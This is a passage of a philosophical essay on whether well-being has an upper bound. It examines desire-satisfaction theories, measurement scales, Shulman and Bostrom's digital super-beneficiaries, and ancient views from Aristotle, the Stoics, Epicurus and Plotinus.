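# Upper Bounds on Well-Being in Desire-Satisfaction, Objective-List and Perfectionist Theories

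## What it would mean for well-being to have a ceiling

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the one living it. It differs from the life's moral worth and its usefulness to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and help its recipients whether or not it benefits the giver. Well-being can belong to a moment or to a whole life, and a life that goes well overall can include dreadful periods. A ceiling, or upper bound, on well-being is a level that no possible subject, or no subject of a certain kind, can exceed.

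A ceiling usually turns up as a by-product of some view about what well-being consists in. Three families of view seem to produce one.

### Three families of theory

Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the world fulfils the subject's desires. They owe much of their popularity to welfare economists, who turned to preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and people reveal their preferences in their choices. The simplest lifetime version adds up all the fulfilled desires, so it implausibly counts each dose as a benefit to an imagined addict who wakes every morning craving a free drug that gives no pleasure, and always gets it. Other versions give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or count only what a fully informed person would want. On any of these versions, a subject who gets everything it wants seems to have nothing left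 to gain.

On an objective-list theory, several things are good for a subject whether or not the subject wants them. Most lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and some include moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation. Well-being may have a ceiling on such a theory because these goods may saturate, with each addition counting for less. For example, a fortieth friend probably adds less to a life than a second.

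Perfectionism is the view that a being's good is to develop and exercise well the capacities characteristic of its nature. It goes back to Aristotle, and many philosophers treat it as a kind of objective-list theory that explains why things belong on the list. On this view, knowledge is good for humans because acquiring it perfects human nature. The word "perfect" almost implies a ceiling on well-being, since a being whose nature is already perfect can't be perfected further.

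Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and a total measured this way has no upper limit. The life of a barely sentient oyster with enough centuries of faint enjoyment would contain more well-being than an eighty-year human life, however rich. Many people reject simple hedonism for this reason, and some of them may want a theory that sets an upper limit on well-being.

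### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The best-known creature with no such limit is the "utility monster" in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was attacking utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce the greatest total well-being. A utility monster gains enormously more from any sacrifice by others than they lose, so if only the total counts, everyone else should be sacrificed to it. Nozick spends two sentences on the example, in a discussion of what people owe to animals, and doesn't describe the monster's life.

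In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) worked out how good the utility monster's life would have to be. If billions of people lived on starvation rations so that the monster could have everything else, a small fraction of its resources would relieve a vast amount of misery. Leaving those resources with the monster would produce more total well-being only if its life were millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit asks the reader to think of the luckiest person they know, and then of a life a million times as much worth living. The gap would resemble the one between the best human lives and the lives of oysters, if oysters are conscious at all. Parfit wrote that nobody can imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way". He called the monster a deep impossibility, meaning that its existence would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature.

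Parfit was less settled on how much follows from this. In 1984 he allowed that even a deep impossibility may be a partial test of a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he concluded that Nozick's monster was not a good objection, because we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine. Neither remark is an argument that well-being has a limit. If anything, the oyster comparison counts against a limit, since an oyster presumably could not imagine a human life either, yet human lives exist.

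Human nature is also no obstacle if the utility monster need not be human. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made that case for minds that run on computers, assuming such minds can have well-being, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They dropped Nozick's label as pejorative and defined a *super-beneficiary* as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Their nine paths to superhuman welfare are reproductive capacity (software copies fast), cost of living, subjective speed (more experience per hour on the clock), hedonic skew (a larger share of time spent in pleasure), hedonic range (pleasures no human brain can produce), inexpensive preferences, preference strength, objective-list goods and flourishing, and mind scale.

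Shulman and Bostrom's definition concerns efficiency rather than how well anyone fares. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates a single mind that outweighs a human with a crowd of minds that does so. The objection seems right. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as many months of life, yet none of the ten need be any better off than the human. A ceiling on individual well-being is irrelevant to this case, but it matters for their bolder claim that a digital mind could itself have far more of what makes a life good.

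### Kinds of ceiling

A ceiling on well-being can be an attained maximum, which some life can reach, or an unattained limit, which lives can approach but never reach. If well-being were the share of one's desires that the world fulfils, a subject with every desire fulfilled would be at an attained maximum, and nothing could make its life better. For an unattained limit, suppose that having *n* friends contributes 100 × (1 − 2^(−n)) to a life. One friend gives 50, two give 75, and three give 87.5. Every new friend helps, but no number of friends brings the contribution to 100. With an attained maximum, there could be a subject whom nobody can benefit, whereas with an unattained limit everyone can always gain something, though the gains shrink towards zero.

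Ceilings also differ in whom they cover. The most common position, invariabilism, is that one account of well-being holds for every subject, including other animals and perhaps AI systems. Some philosophers instead propose one theory for humans and another for non-humans. A ceiling that follows from the human theory would then leave open whether non-humans have one. Even a single account can set different ceilings for different kinds of being. If each being's good is to realise its own nature, a perfect human and a perfect dog are both at the top of their range, but this doesn't settle how well off another kind of being could be.

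A limit on well-being could be biological or hold in principle. Shulman and Bostrom begin with biological limits. Humans have limited lifespans and a limited capacity for joy, hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom reduces repeated pleasures. These are facts about evolved brains, and an engineer might design a mind without them. A limit in principle would follow from what well-being is, so no engineering could raise it.

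It can be hard to tell whether a ceiling holds in principle or only for minds of a certain size. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even if a pleasure is so intense that it takes up a mind's whole attention, a larger, "more conscious" mind might contain a greater amount of the same pleasure. If they are right, a pleasure that seems maximal in principle, because nothing could be more absorbing, is a limit only for minds of that size.

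A ceiling on well-being counts against the claim about digital minds only if it holds in principle and for all minds. It doesn't matter whether any life reaches it.

### Scales

Whether well-being has a bound, and whether one life is vastly better than another, depend on what the numbers in a scale of well-being stand for. An ordinal scale records only which lives are better than which. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, compares it to the Mohs scale of hardness, which gives diamond 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2. The numbers add up, but diamond's hardness is in no sense the sum of the other two. Any other numbers in the same order would do equally well, and this makes trouble for ceilings. Here are four lives on two scales:

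| Life | *x* | 100(1 − e^(−x)) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 63.2 |
| Q | 2 | 86.5 |
| R | 3 | 95.0 |
| S | 10 | 99.995 |

Both columns rank the lives S, R, Q, P from best to worst, and the two scales would agree on the order of any other lives too. But *x* has no upper limit, while the right-hand column never reaches 100. If the only facts about well-being are facts about order, the two scales are equally correct. We could then add or remove a ceiling by changing the scale, so there would be no answer to whether well-being has a bound.

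If some possible life is at least as good as every other, then well-being has a maximum on every scale that preserves the ordering of lives. But the ordering alone doesn't determine how far below that maximum other lives are.

Information about how much better one life is than another settles whether well-being has a ceiling. On *x*, the step from Q to R is as large as the step from P to Q, but on the other scale it is little more than a third as large. A theory that includes such comparisons needs an interval scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature, which represents ratios of differences. Two interval scales for the same thing can differ only in their unit and starting point, so one is *a* times the other plus *b*, with *a* positive. If the original scale never exceeds *M*, the new one never exceeds *aM* + *b*, so it is bounded too. The relabelling in the table is ruled out because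 it changes the ratios of differences.

Saying that one life is "a million times as much worth living" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a non-arbitrary zero. A room at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because 0 °C is just the freezing point of water. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher (2000) adopts a ratio scale for lives, with 0 at the boundary of a life worth living and 100 for the best lives known from history, acquaintance or fiction. The scale continues past 100, so Parfit's million-fold life would score 100 million. Kitcher reasons that if correct scales could disagree about the ratio between a splendid life and a barely worthwhile one, then repeatedly switching scales could make that ratio as small as we like, and talk of one life going vastly better than another would be empty. On this argument, such talk requires a fixed ratio, but the argument does not prove that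 well-being has one.

Nebel doubts that fixing a zero is enough, since "merely calling some temperature zero doesn't make it zero temperature", and the same holds for lives. In *Better than nothing*, Campbell Brown (2023) considers defining a life worth living as one that is better for the person than never existing, one that contains more good than bad, or one that is better than an empty life, such as a permanent coma. Brown finds that each definition conflicts with some view about the value of lives. For example, some philosophers think existing and not existing can't be compared from the person's own point of view. On their view, the first definition would leave no life good, bad or neutral.

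The scale must also be common to different subjects. Economists often start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, which derives a utility function from an agent's choices among gambles. As Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, the strength of a preference then has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so a human's 60 and a digital mind's 60 need not stand for the same thing. One remedy is to stretch every agent's utilities over the same range, which has large consequences for ceilings. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a paper in economic theory, says that notions of interpersonal comparison have "frustrated nearly all attempts" to give them formal meaning in the standard framework. The paper builds a common unit from preference orderings alone, but states that this unit does not measure how happy anyone is. Objective-list theorists have an easier task,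 at least at first, because they can compare the knowledge or friendship in two lives directly.

### Headroom

Suppose a theory does supply a common interval scale and a ceiling. What matters next is how close to the ceiling people already are. Call the ceiling *C*, the level of a flourishing human life *F*, and the level of a life barely worth living *B*. Headroom is the distance from the flourishing human to the ceiling, with the distance from the barely worthwhile life to the flourishing one as the unit:

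headroom = (*C* − *F*) / (*F* − *B*)

Suppose the ceiling is 100 and a life barely worth living is at 0. If a flourishing human is at 60, headroom is 40/60, or two-thirds, and the best-off possible being would be less far above us than we are above a life barely worth living. If a flourishing human is at 1, headroom is 99, and the same ceiling leaves room for a life a hundred times as far above 0 as the best human lives. Even that would rule out Parfit's monster, which needs a headroom of nearly a million.

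Headroom is a ratio of differences, so changing the scale's unit or starting point doesn't affect it. It avoids Nebel's worry because it uses the barely worthwhile life as a reference point without assuming that this life is a true zero. But it does depend on where that reference point lies. If the ceiling is 100 and the human is at 60, moving the barely worthwhile life from 0 to 50 raises headroom from two-thirds to 4. A theory's headroom is therefore only as well founded as its account of which lives are barely worth living, and Brown found no definition that suits every theory.

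### The argument from a ceiling

With these pieces one can state exactly how a limit on well-being would tell against Shulman and Bostrom:

1. Well-being has a ceiling.
2. Flourishing humans are already near it.
3. The ceiling applies to whole lives and not only to moments.

So no digital mind could fare vastly better than a flourishing human.

The conclusion follows if the ceiling is one in principle and covers all minds, and if "near" means that the gap between humans and the ceiling is small. It needs every premise. Without the claim that humans are near the top, the ceiling could be a hundred or a million human lives' worth of well-being above us, which would leave room for super-beneficiaries. There is also reason to be suspicious of that claim. Shulman and Bostrom remark that it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds happened to be the best at turning resources into well-being,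 though less of one on theories that anchor well-being in human nature. A ceiling just above the happiest humans would be a similar coincidence, and someone who believes in it needs to explain it. The premise about whole lives is needed because a limit on how good any moment can be would still allow a very fast mind to have thousands of such moments in each of ours.

The premises must also all hold on the same theory. A perfectionist may have good grounds for thinking that some humans come close to the human ideal, and a desire theorist may have good grounds for thinking that no subject can do better than to get everything it wants. Combining these claims proves nothing, because the perfectionist's ideal may be a ceiling only for humans, and few humans may get anywhere near the desire theorist's ceiling.

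## The ancient view that happiness is complete and cannot be increased

The oldest arguments for a ceiling on well-being come from Greek philosophy and concern *eudaimonia*. Translators usually write "happiness", but the word means a life that goes well rather than a cheerful mood. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle remarked in the fourth century BC that nearly everyone equates being happy with living well, but that people disagree about what happiness consists in. A generation later, the Stoics and Epicurus disagreed sharply about this, but both concluded that a person can become as happy as it is possible to be, and that more time would then add nothing.

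### Aristotle's complete good

People make bridles for riding, and cavalry ride for victory. Aristotle argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". So he looked for an end that people want for itself and that is the reason they want everything else.

Aristotle set two tests for the chief good. It must be complete ("final" in W. D. Ross's translation), meaning that people always choose it for itself and never as a means to anything else. Honour, pleasure and virtue fail this test because people choose them partly for the sake of happiness, even though they would also choose them if nothing came of them. The chief good must also be self-sufficient, meaning that on its own it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. The life he means is one shared with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow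 citizens, not a solitary one, though he says the list has to stop somewhere before it reaches friends of friends.

A life that lacks nothing seems to be one that cannot be improved, but scholars have long disputed what Aristotle meant by his next remark. In Ross's translation, people think happiness more desirable than anything else, without counting it as one good among others. If it were counted that way, adding even the least of goods would make it more desirable, because more goods are always more desirable than fewer. Ross supplied the "if" and the "would". The Greek has only a participle, roughly "but counted in, clearly more desirable with the least of goods", so a translator has to decide whether Aristotle is describing something that could happen.

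On Ross's reading, adding another good could not make happiness better, because happiness already includes every good worth having for itself. On the rival reading, Aristotle is making an ordinary comparison. Happiness is better than any other single good, but happiness with a small extra good is better still, just as a gold coin is worth more than any other coin in a purse but slightly less than a gold coin and a copper one together.

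Ross's reading fits the words just before, since a life that a small good would improve seems to lack that good. The rival reading fits Aristotle's later definition of happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, which looks like one good rather than all of them. He then says that happiness seems to need prosperity "in addition". He treats friends, riches and political power as instruments of noble action, and says that childlessness or the death of good friends mars a happy life.

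The rival reading plainly puts no ceiling at happiness, and Ross's may not either. Nobody can add a coin to your money from outside, because any coin you gain becomes part of your money, yet the total can grow. A happiness that includes every kind of good might likewise include more or less of each. For happiness to be a ceiling, Aristotle would have to hold that a happy life contains every kind of good in full measure, and in the *Politics* (VII.1) he comes close to denying it. He writes there that external goods are like tools, and that having more than a certain amount of them harms their owner or does nothing, but that goods of the soul are more useful the more of them there are.

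Thomas Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* cites this passage against Martha Nussbaum, who reads Aristotle as wanting society to lift citizens over a threshold but not to improve the lives of those already above it. Hurka takes Aristotle to mean that more of an intrinsic good is always better. That seems the natural reading, but it doesn't imply that well-being is unbounded, because more could always be better even if well-being had an upper limit that no life reaches.

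Arguing against Plato's eternal Form of the Good, Aristotle says that a good thing is no better for being eternal, just as a white thing that lasts for years is no whiter than one that perishes in a day. Yet he also says that happiness takes a complete life, because one swallow does not make a summer. He says this largely because luck can change. Priam, king of Troy, prospered until old age and then met with disaster, and nobody calls a man who ended like that happy. This reason makes a fairly long life necessary for happiness, but it doesn't imply that an even longer life would be happier.

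### The Stoics on virtue without degrees

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that happiness has an upper limit. Cicero's *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues from 45 BC, gives the fullest surviving statement of their case through the character of the Roman senator Cato.

Cato begins with newborn creatures, which seek what preserves them before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. Humans start the same way. As their reason develops, they notice an order in good conduct and come to value it above the things they first wanted, as someone may come to care more for a new friend than for the person who introduced them. Health and wealth are then things a wise person chooses among, not goods. Cato compares such a person to an archer whose end is to do everything possible to aim straight, and for whom hitting the mark is worth choosing but is not the end.

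If virtue is the only good, a wise person has all the good there is. Cato adds that there can't be more or less of this good. He says bodily advantages disappear beside virtue as the light of a lamp does in sunshine, a drop of honey in the Aegean, or a sixpence in the riches of Croesus. These comparisons make the advantages tiny but not nothing, because Croesus is still richer by sixpence. Cato's comparison with a shoe supports his claim better. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, a bigger shoe is no better than one that fits, and many shoes are no better than few. Virtue is likewise a fit between conduct and nature, so it can't increase once conduct fits.

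He makes the same point about how long happiness lasts. Some people argue that since good health is worth more the longer it lasts, wisdom must be too. Cato answers that they might as well say an easy childbirth would be better if it took longer. He holds that happiness depends on getting things right, so a long period of it is no more desirable than a short one.

Joseph Raz, a twentieth-century legal and political philosopher, held a similar but milder view. According to Hurka, Raz thinks that a happy person cannot become happier, just as a perfectly round circle cannot become rounder. Hurka grants that another ice cream might not make a happy person happier, but argues that a more intense satisfaction with life as a whole would. The Stoics can reply, as Raz cannot, that happiness doesn't consist in satisfaction with one's life.

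The Stoics held that misery, like happiness, does not come in degrees. They argued that a person who has made some progress towards virtue is as miserable as one who has made none, just as a man drowning near the surface can no more breathe than one on the seabed. Well-being therefore has only two levels. A wise man is at the upper level even under torture, and Plato, if he fell short of perfect wisdom, was as badly off as a tyrant.

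Cicero replies to Cato in his own voice. The Stoics argued that whatever is good is praiseworthy and whatever is praiseworthy is honourable, so only what is honourable, namely virtue, is good. Cicero calls this proof a dagger of lead, because Aristotle's followers reject the first premise, holding that health and strength are good but not praiseworthy. He also rejects the comparison with drowning. A person may be either able to breathe or not, but a patient being treated for dim eyesight sees a little better each day, and people who work at virtue seem to improve in the same gradual way.

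The Peripatetics, Aristotle's followers, held that bodily and external goods add something to happiness, though very little compared with virtue. Cicero says that if a man has lived enjoyably for ten years, one more equally enjoyable month adds something, though going without it would not have destroyed his happiness. The Stoics said that a wise man would prefer virtue with an oil-flask to virtue alone, but would be no happier for having the flask. Cicero finds this laughable as an account of bodily goods in general, since being tortured on the rack feels nothing like losing an oil-flask.

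Later in the dialogues Piso, who defends the Peripatetics, concludes that every wise man is happy but that one can be happier than another. He contrasts Quintus Metellus, who saw three of his sons become consuls, with Regulus, who died in captivity from hunger and lack of sleep. Cicero asks Piso how a wise captive can be happy if captivity is an evil, and how anything could make him happier if he already has enough for happiness. Cicero thinks only the Stoics are consistent here, and he compares their system to geometry, in which anyone who grants the premises must grant everything else.

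Piso answers that a whole takes its name from its larger part. A good crop is still a good crop with a stalk of wild oats in it. I think this answers Cicero's objection, because "happy" can work like "tall". There is a minimum height for counting as tall, but one tall person can still be taller than another.

The Stoic ceiling also depends partly on a choice of words. A Stoic would say that Metellus's life was no happier than Regulus's, but that it was "preferable". On this view health has value, and people have reason to select it, but it isn't a good. Piso protests that he gives health no more value than the Stoics do and simply calls it "good", as people ordinarily do. If "preferable" means preferable for Metellus himself, two lives at the Stoic ceiling can still differ in how well they go for the people living them, so the ceiling is on something narrower than well-being. To keep a ceiling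 on well-being, a Stoic must insist that Metellus's life went no better for him than Regulus's did for Regulus, which is consistent but hard to believe.

### Epicurus on the limit of pleasure

Epicurus taught in Athens at the same time as Zeno and held that pleasure is the only good. Pleasure has no upper limit on Bentham's measure, so to hold that happiness can be complete, Epicurus had to deny both that pleasure can keep intensifying and that more time brings more of it.

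Epicurus set a limit on pleasure in the *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of short sayings meant for memorising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few of them may come from his close associates. The third doctrine places the limit of pleasure at the removal of all pain. The eighteenth adds that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot grow. According to the nineteenth, infinite time and finite time "hold an equal amount of pleasure" if one measures the limits of pleasure by reason. In the twentieth, the body supposes that pleasure has no limits and needs infinite time, but the mind understands the body's limits, sheds its fears about eternity, and can leave life without feeling that it missed any part of the best one. The twenty-first concludes that nobody needs to compete for more, because what removes want is easy to get.

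Torquatus, the Epicurean in Cicero's dialogues, describes a person whose lot "will not admit of further improvement". This person fears neither death nor the gods, expects any severe pain to be short, and keeps his past pleasures alive in memory.

Cicero attacks the limit on intensity in Book II of *De Finibus*. He asks Torquatus whether a thirsty man enjoys drinking. Torquatus says yes, and distinguishes the "kinetic" pleasure of quenching a thirst from the "static" pleasure of having quenched it. He holds that static pleasure is the highest kind and that kinetic pleasures only vary it. Cicero then asks whether a man who isn't thirsty, and mixes a drink for someone else, feels as much pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus complains of quibbling and asks for speeches instead of questions.

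Cicero holds that people can be in pleasure, in pain, or in a state between the two, and that most people are in the middle state most of the time. Hieronymus of Rhodes made freedom from pain the goal of life but did not call it pleasure, while Aristippus made active enjoyment the goal and did not count freedom from pain as pleasure. Cicero thinks Epicurus wanted both and had no right to call them both pleasure. This objection matters for Epicurus's claim that pleasure has an upper limit. Freedom from pain has an obvious maximum, because there can't be less than no pain. Active enjoyment has no obvious maximum, and Epicurus gets one only by treating it as a mere variation on painlessness.

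Cicero was a biased but well-informed witness to Epicureanism. *Cicero's Rhetoric of Anti-Epicureanism* cites Inwood's conclusion that his arguments against it in *De Finibus* were meant to air the issues and "to kill its influence at Rome". *The Loeb Editor's Introduction* mentions that he attended the lectures of an Epicurean, also named Zeno, in Athens. The drink example is a good one whatever his motives.

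Cicero has a stronger objection to Epicurus's claim that time does not increase pleasure. A Stoic can say that time adds nothing to happiness, because virtue doesn't accumulate. But if pleasure is the good, a lifetime of it should contain more good than an afternoon. If pain is worse the longer it lasts, pleasure should be better the longer it lasts. Otherwise, Cicero says, Jupiter is no happier than Epicurus, since both enjoy the highest pleasure and Jupiter merely enjoys it for ever.

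The Epicureans do count duration in the case of pain. Their standard consolation is that severe pain is short and long pain is light, and brevity would be no comfort if an hour of agony were as bad as a year of it. One way to reconcile this with their claim that infinite time holds no more pleasure than finite time, though no ancient text states it, is to give each moment a negative score equal to the amount of pain in it and add up the scores over a life. A year of agony then scores far worse than an hour, and a painless life scores zero whether it lasts twenty years or for ever.

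If a painless life scores zero, it is no better than a life nobody ever lives, which also scores zero. The modern view that only frustrated preferences count has the same implication, and some of its defenders accept it. Epicurus would have rejected it, since Torquatus insists that freedom from pain is the most intense pleasure possible. But a positive good that lasts longer should amount to more. So Epicurus needs a further argument to hold both that painlessness has positive value and that the value of a whole life has a ceiling.

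### Plotinus on happiness and time

Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism, devotes *Enneads* I,5 to whether happiness increases as it lasts, and argues that it does not. His main reason is that happiness is an actual condition of a person, and only the present is actual. Past happiness no longer exists, so it cannot add to present happiness.

Plotinus argues that happiness does not increase with time. If it did, the gods would be happier today than they used to be, and their bliss would never be perfect. Someone who has contemplated the truth for longer may be happier because he has seen it more deeply, but if he hasn't, a single glance would have given him as much. Memory doesn't add to happiness either, since there is little pleasure in recalling yesterday's excellent dinner and still less in recalling one from ten years ago. Good deeds don't add to it because the good lies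 in the disposition that prompted them, and even a wicked man may save his country.

Misery is the hardest case for Plotinus, because a long illness seems worse than a short one. He replies that a long illness is worse because it wears the body down, and that if the patient's condition never deteriorated, there would be only the trouble of the present moment. But suppose two people have equally bad toothaches that never get worse, one lasting an hour and the other a year. Plotinus is right that neither person is worse off than the other during the first hour, but almost anyone would still choose the hour-long toothache for their own sake.

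Plotinus asks why past happiness shouldn't be added up when past time is. He answers that we may count years that are over, as we might count the dead, but that it is absurd to treat past happiness as if it still existed. This comes close to conceding that past happiness can be counted too, since a count of the dead doesn't require any of them to be alive. Fifty happy years can be more than one in the same sense, without anyone possessing all fifty at once. Plotinus has shown that a person's well-being at a moment doesn't rise merely because earlier moments were good. But his argument that only the present is real doesn't settle whether a longer happy life contains more well-being overall.

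He also leaves more room than the Stoics do for a happy person to be happier. He says that greater happiness is the reward of higher virtue, and that what counts is the highest level a person has reached. So time adds nothing to happiness, but his argument sets no limit on how much happier one person could be than another.

### Hobbes on felicity

Despite their disagreements, these philosophers all thought that the best life reaches a point of completion. Thomas Hobbes denied this. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that the greatest good of the old moral philosophers does not exist, and he defined felicity as continual success in getting the things one desires from time to time. Each success leads only to the next desire. Hobbes thought that life is motion, and that a person whose desires had ended could no more go on living than one whose senses had stopped. On his view, no living person can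 have the lasting tranquillity that Epicurus recommended.

Aristotle argued that desire would be empty if every aim served a further one. A follower of Hobbes can reply that dinner is worth having even though we will want breakfast tomorrow. Each desire has its own object, and getting that object counts as a success whether or not the series of desires ever ends.

Hobbes's definition rules out a final state of rest, but it doesn't imply that well-being has no ceiling, because it leaves open whether anyone can do better than to succeed every time. Suppose two people always get what they want, but one wants very little and the other a great deal. Both enjoy continual success, and the definition doesn't settle whether the second has more felicity or merely more desires.

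## Desire satisfaction as a share, as a total and as a utility scale

Hobbes's definition of felicity leaves unclear whether someone who wants a great deal and gets it fares better than someone who wants little and gets it. Modern desire-satisfaction theories initially leave the same question open. They all agree that, other things being equal, it is better for a person to have a given desire satisfied than frustrated. Hemmerich (2023) points out in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that this settles little, because it only compares two outcomes for a desire the person already has. It leaves open whether gaining or losing a desire makes anyone better off, and how well off anyone is overall. A theory also needs a rule for combining desires.

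Whether well-being has a ceiling depends on how a theory combines the satisfaction of individual desires. No desire can be more than fully satisfied, so each can contribute only so much. But that limit doesn't cap the total if the number of desires can keep growing.

### Three rules for combining desires

Suppose that three people have desires of equal strength. Nine of A's ten desires are satisfied, 900 of B's 1,000, and all three of C's.

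On the share view, well-being is the proportion of a person's desires that the world fulfils, with strong desires counting for more. If *D* is the strength of a desire and *S* is how far it is satisfied, from 0 to 1, then

share = Σ *D* × *S* / Σ *D*

On the balance view, well-being is satisfaction minus frustration:

balance = Σ *D* × *S* − Σ *D* × (1 − *S*)

| Person | Desires | Satisfied | Share | Balance |
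|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 8 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 800 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The share view ranks C first and ties A with B. The balance view ranks B first, then A, then C. The closely related total view counts only satisfied desires, giving A 9, B 900 and C 3, so its ranking is the same as the balance view's.

Only the share view puts an upper bound on well-being here, and C has already reached it. On the balance view, any number of desires can add to the sum, so a sum higher than B's is always possible.

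The share view's ceiling seems too easy to reach. A could reach it by ceasing to want the tenth thing, without gaining anything. Hemmerich describes Anna, a depressed woman who has lost every desire except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she satisfies. Her share is 1, so on this view nobody could be better off than she is. If she lost that desire too, her share would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so she would have no level of well-being.

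The view also implies, strangely, that a new disappointment can make someone at the bottom of the scale better off. Hemmerich counts an aversion as a desire of negative strength, so the scale runs from −1 to 1. Someone with one aversion, to a thing that has happened, is at −1. If they then form an equally strong desire that goes unsatisfied, they rise to −1/2.

The balance view avoids these results, since Anna scores only 1 and every new disappointment lowers a person's score. But it makes B, who has a hundred frustrated desires, more than 260 times as well off as C, who has none. People who admire a simple life will find this hard to accept. Barrett (2021), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, accepts the total view, which has a similar implication, and argues that it can answer the standard objections about people who gain or lose desires. Depression strongly favours adding over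 dividing, because any rule that gives Anna the top score fails to reflect something that is wrong with her life.

The global view counts only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it. In its usual form, the best life for someone is the one they most want to lead (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). The figures for A, B and C don't settle how the three compare on this view, because a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction overall. Whether well-being has a ceiling depends on how the person ranks possible lives. If A would always prefer a life one year longer, A's ranking has no top, but if C prefers no other life to the one C has, C's life is at the top of C's ranking. This doesn't show that C is better off than A, since the two rankings have no common scale.

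Surveys supply such a scale by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, often from 0 to 10, where 10 means "completely satisfied". *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), a critique of the view that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life, identifies that view with the global desire theory. If the two views are the same, the global desire theory puts a ceiling on well-being, because nobody can be more than completely satisfied. As on the share view, people reach the ceiling when their lives fully match what they want from them, so a hermit and an explorer can both be at 10 however different their ambitions.

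### Parfit's addict

The standard objection to adding up desires is Parfit's example of an addict who craves a free drug every morning and always gets it. Parfit imagines offering the first injection to someone who accepts such a theory, as a way of making their life go better. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if they don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit thinks hardly anyone would accept the offer.

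Suppose that A accepts and lives another thirty years. If each craving is only as strong as one of A's other desires, A gains 10,950 satisfied desires, and A's balance rises from 8 to 10,958. A's share also rises, from 0.9 to 0.9999, so the objection applies to the share view too.

The two views do disagree if A hates being an addict. Suppose that every day A also wishes to be free of the drug, half as strongly as A craves it. A's balance is still 5,483, but the share drops to 0.67. On the share view, the drug makes A worse off because A now has so many frustrated desires, while on the balance view A can resent the addiction every day for thirty years and still be much better off for it.

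Parfit's own answer was the global view. Someone who considers both lives as wholes would prefer the one without the drug, and the daily cravings don't count. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, shows that this view gives the wrong answer in another case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you divert it onto a track where it will kill you instead. You wanted this more than the alternative, so if the best life for you is the one you most want, dying was in your interest, which is absurd. The balance view avoids this result because death deprives you of the satisfactions you would have had later. Heathwood compares the two cases to Scylla and Charybdis, since a theory that avoids one problem runs into the other.

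Heathwood mentions people who live in the moment and never form desires about their whole lives, and presumably most animals don't form them either. A theory on which nothing benefits these people and animals is hard to believe, though an idealised version could ask what they would want if they thought about their lives as a whole.

### Desires that are already satisfied

Hemmerich argues that *trivially satisfied* desires, which are already satisfied when a person forms them, are a worse problem for adding up desires than the addict, who at least has to take the drug. Gertrude, aged 80, forms the desire to live past 70. This isn't bizarre, since many people want a long life for its own sake. She then forms the desire to live past 65, then 60, then 55. Each new desire adds to her balance, and each raises her share if she was below the maximum. Hemmerich separates these desires from feeling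 grateful or glad to have lived so long, which might really be good for her. Without such feelings, it is hard to believe that Gertrude gains anything.

One might reply that Gertrude's desires aren't independent, since anyone who has lived past 70 has also lived past 65. Hemmerich answers with the case of Halima, who is adopting a child. She wants to care for this child as her own, and she has always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire necessarily satisfies the second, yet both seem to count.

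Excluding trivially satisfied desires by stipulation doesn't help either. Suppose Dorothy strongly desires to live past 50. Her desire would count if she formed it a second before her fiftieth birthday but not a second after. To avoid this, a theorist could also exclude desires that will almost certainly come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. But then if Eve wants to see her friend Florence, it would be good for her to meet Florence by arrangement but not to bump into her on a train.

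Shulman and Bostrom imagine one mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, and another that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. They present such minds, whose desires are trivially satisfied, as a way to produce well-being with few resources. On the share view, the star-preferring mind has the maximum well-being of 1. It fares better than any human with even one unfulfilled wish, and exactly as well as Anna. But the scale starts at 0, where none of one's desires are satisfied, so the mind is at most 1 better off than any human. It cannot be vastly better off than people whose share is already high.

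On the balance view, the star-lover's well-being is only as great as the strength of its one desire. If that desire is of ordinary strength, the star-lover is worse off than A. To make it better off, an engineer would have to give it more desires. It could want there to be at least one star, at least two, and so on up to a billion, and it would then have a billion satisfied desires with almost no extra resources. Anyone who doubts that Gertrude gains from her fourth desire should doubt that this mind gains from its billionth. The balance view sets no upper bound on well-being, but this easy way of exceeding human levels relies on the view's least believable implication, that acquiring new satisfied desires makes one better off. Antifrustrationists hold that new satisfied desires add nothing, so on their view the engineer's method would not work at all.

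### Restricting which desires count

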